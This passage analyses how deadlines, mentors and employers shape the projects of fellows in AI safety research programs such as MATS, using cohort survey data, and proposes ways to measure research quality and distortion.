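Machine learning conferences combine a race with a deadline, because a team that misses the date has to wait for the next conference, and a rival can publish in the meantime. Given the biology results, some loss of quality seems likely in the last weeks before submission. The size of that loss is hard to guess, partly because a deadline can also stop a team from adding unnecessary experiments.

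One way to test whether deadlines affect fellows' research is to compare cohorts that end at different times relative to major conference deadlines. Programs and conferences set their dates separately, so one cohort may finish a week after a major deadline and the next cohort two months before one. Few applicants would choose a cohort for that reason, so the fellows and mentors should be fairly similar. Comparing papers that fellows sent to conferences with papers they sent to a journal without a deadline would be a weaker test, because fellows probably choose the journal for longer or slower projects, and the papers would have differed anyway.

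A program could have outsiders check papers from several such cohorts without knowing which cohort each paper came from. They would record whether the released code reproduces the main reported number, how many times the authors ran the main experiment, and whether an obvious comparison is missing. Conference acceptance would be a worse measure because reviewers judge what the authors chose to include, and a rushed team can leave out a result it had no time to investigate.

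The checkers should also look at the projects that produced no paper. If a nearby deadline leads some teams to give up, the remaining papers could look better on average even though the cohort as a whole did worse.

### Two MATS cohorts with the same milestones

More MATS fellows came to see their publication record as an obstacle during summer 2023 than during the following winter. MATS attributed the difference to less pivoting and more publishable projects in the winter. Supporters of fixed deliverables can say that the winter fellows learned to stay with a project until they had something to show. Critics can say that those fellows stopped following the evidence and started pursuing what conferences accept. Both explanations are consistent with the survey answers.

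The milestones also cannot explain the change by themselves, because both cohorts had the same two, a research plan and a closing talk. MATS redesigned the plan between the cohorts, but a document modeled on a grant application seems unlikely to stop people from pivoting, and much else had changed too.

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of main program | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
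| Mentors new to MATS | 5 of 15 | 16 of 23 |
| Work on the inner mechanisms of AI models | About a fifth of projects | 37% of talks |
| Staff support | Optional coaching | Research managers for most fellows |
| Publication record as an obstacle | Rose to 75% | Fell, but still the most common |
| Software engineering experience as an obstacle | Rose | Fell |
| Mentors' average rating of research taste | 7.1 out of 10 | 7.2 out of 10 |

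Two extra weeks could easily determine whether a fellow expects to get a paper out of a project. The kind of research may also matter. MATS said that empirical work dominated the winter cohort more than any earlier one, and experiments on language models are probably easier to turn into a conference paper than open-ended theory.

The answers about software engineering are a further reason for caution. In both cohorts, they moved in the same direction as the answers about publications, though by amounts small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps the summer fellows had learned how strong the competition for jobs was and become more worried about everything on their CVs. MATS listed this as a possible reason for the summer results, along with fellows changing their career plans. Also, hardly any fellow can start a project and have a paper accepted within ten weeks, so most of the answers about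 publications must reflect what fellows expected to publish.

Some of the pivoting in summer 2023 was deliberate. In a discussion after the program, a member of the MATS team said that some mentors play down research output and encourage fellows to pivot often so that they develop better judgment. The plan for those fellows allowed for ending the summer without a publishable result.

The mentors' ratings show no sign that frequent pivoting gave the summer cohort better research taste, or that the winter cohort gained anything from its greater focus. The ratings can't really settle the matter, though, because different mentors rated the two cohorts.

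One finding hints that mentors mattered more than deadlines. Among summer fellows who rated their mentors equally highly, those who credited more of the program's value to mentorship were also more likely to stop seeing their publication record as an obstacle. MATS took this to mean that mentors were especially valuable to the fellows who succeeded in publishing. The cause could just as plausibly run the other way, since fellows whose projects are going well have good reason to be grateful to their mentors.

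### The larger influence of mentors and employers

The choice of mentors can easily affect what fellows study more than anything a program does with its milestones. In winter 2023–24, 44% of MATS fellows' research was on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and 17% was on overseeing or controlling AI systems. MATS planned to move these shares to 35% and 27% in the next cohort by changing its mix of mentors, a larger shift than any plausible change to a closing talk would produce. At about the same time, ERA, by contrast, was expecting two thirds of its fellows to work on governance, including technical governance.

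Employers also influence the choice. Before the winter career fair, 23 MATS fellows named the organizations they most wanted to meet, and the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter who works on AI policy suspected that fellows want to join these companies because they like the research, but also choose that research because they want to join the companies. A DeepMind researcher replied that the preferences made sense because the companies had some of the best teams in the fields that many fellows had chosen.

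Deliverables could still affect which question a fellow picks within a mentor's area. Of two fellows with the same interpretability mentor, one might study a small puzzle in one model while the other studies a doubtful assumption behind the whole method. Both projects would fall under the same heading in a table of research areas, so a program that wants to detect this distortion has to record each fellow's question.

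### What mentors got out of it

Mentors are well placed to judge whether a fellow's project was useful, because they usually know what their own research needed. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors what they had hoped to gain and what they actually gained. Expectations and results mostly matched, though slightly more mentors reported helping new researchers or gaining mentoring experience than had expected to. The largest exception was research progress, as far fewer mentors said that MATS had advanced their agenda than had expected it to.

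Yet the same mentors thought most of their fellows could publish at a top conference within a year. Together, these answers suggest that a fellow can be capable of publishable work without advancing the mentor's research much. Critics would predict roughly this, but it is also what anyone would expect from beginners with ten weeks.

MATS blamed high expectations among first-time mentors, which is reasonable, since most of the mentors were new. But progress on the agenda matters to mentors because mentoring takes time from their own work. Of those surveyed, 74% would otherwise have spent the time on projects they were already pursuing, and 95% said that one more fellow would have slowed their own work.

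Asking the mentors again at the end of the extension would help distinguish between the two explanations. If fellows chose good questions and ran out of time, many more mentors should report progress after another four months. If fellows chose questions mainly because they could answer them by March, the increase should be smaller, unless fellows used the extra months to change their questions. MATS would have to ask about every fellow from the main program, because those who continue are the ones whose mentors already thought well of them.

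### What became of the work

Progress can also appear years later, when the fellow may have left the field or the mentor may have changed direction. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS found that several projects had continued. One alumnus had returned to a doctorate and was trying to turn an idea from the program into a thesis project. Another was in graduate school at Oxford and still working on research begun at MATS. A third had been discussing research with the same mentor for almost two years.

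These examples show that a short program can lead to a longer project, but not how often this happens. People whose projects continued may have been the most eager to describe them.

One alumnus with about ten project ideas and no deadline planned to start with the quicker, more tractable ones, so programs aren't the only source of the preference for quick work. The alumnus also wanted other people to use the results in their research, not just give them a few upvotes and forget them, which is a good reason to finish something small.

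A more systematic check would start from a list of every project in a cohort, including those that ended without a paper. Two years later, somebody would look up four things for each one:

- whether another group has used the result, which is more informative than a passing citation
- whether anyone has rerun the main experiment, and what happened
- whether the fellow or mentor has continued with the question
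- if the project stopped, whether it stopped because of the evidence, lack of time or a new job

Citation counts need adjusting for a paper's age, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. Azoulay and colleagues therefore ranked each paper against others from the same year. In the life sciences, a paper from 1980 needed at least 98 citations to be in the top 5%, while one from 2000 needed only 57. The problem is worse for fellowships, because a paper from a cohort that ended last spring has had hardly any time to be cited. A famous mentor on the author list can also attract citations that have little to do with the fellow's work.

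Replication would take more effort but give clearer evidence about quality. A program could pick 30 papers at random and pay alumni to spend two days on each, first running the released code and then trying one variation, such as a different model. This would take 60 working days, about what one fellow works in a 12-week program. Replication would not show whether the questions were worth asking, so the program would need other evidence for that.

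### Telling distortion from good judgment

A beginner may choose a small project because of pressure from the deadline or because it is a wise choice. The project alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but the two lead to different predictions.

| What a program could record | If deadlines distort the choice | If a small project suits the fellow |
|---|---|---|
| The choice when an extension is promised in advance | A harder question | Usually the same question |
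| The choices of experienced researchers with the same dates | Also small | Harder |
| The mentor's private ranking of the fellow's options | The fellow passes over a better option | The fellow picks one near the top |
| The fellow's questions two years later | Still small | Harder |

The first row is the most useful because a program can turn it into an experiment. It could randomly choose half of its mentor groups and promise their fellows a six-month extension before they settle on a question. Everything else, including the closing talk, would stay the same. Fellows with the promise would expect somewhat more time, which is itself a sensible reason to attempt something harder. But with an acceptance rate of 80%, a typical applicant already expects 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 months, so most of the difference between the groups would come from the certainty of the extension rather than the extra time.

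The promise wouldn't remove the pressure from employers. If fellows who received it still chose small projects, they might be right about their own abilities, or they might be thinking about their next job. The program could ask them privately which question they would choose if nobody outside the program would ever see the result.

The private ranking also has a weakness, because a mentor who wants a paper may rank the options by how publishable they are and so agree with the fellow for the wrong reason. It would be better to have two researchers from outside the program rate each option on how important it is, how likely this fellow is to succeed at it, and how much the fellow would learn. They would have to do this before the work begins, because almost everyone finds a question more sensible once the experiment has worked.

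Programs should also record who thought of the question. Some MATS fellows receive their project from a mentor, so a deadline can have distorted only the mentor's choice of question. One commenter pointed out that a fellow given a ready-made project can produce impressive output without learning how to form ideas or decide between directions. Such a fellow could look successful for two years and then struggle as soon as they had to choose their own direction.

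Finally, data is missing on how often beginners succeed at hard questions. In the earlier example, the open project had a higher expected value than the safe one if its chance of success was above 9%. Suppose a program tracks 100 open projects and 15 succeed. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could be 8%, which would make the safe project the better choice. With 200 projects and the same success rate, the margin shrinks to about 5 points, just enough to rule out 9%.

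If a quarter of fellows took on open projects, a program running three cohorts of 120 fellows each year would need a little over two years to reach 200. Several programs could get there sooner by pooling their records, but they would first have to agree on what counts as an open project and what counts as success. They would also have to include projects that fellows abandoned in week 3, which are easy to miss because nobody wrote them up.
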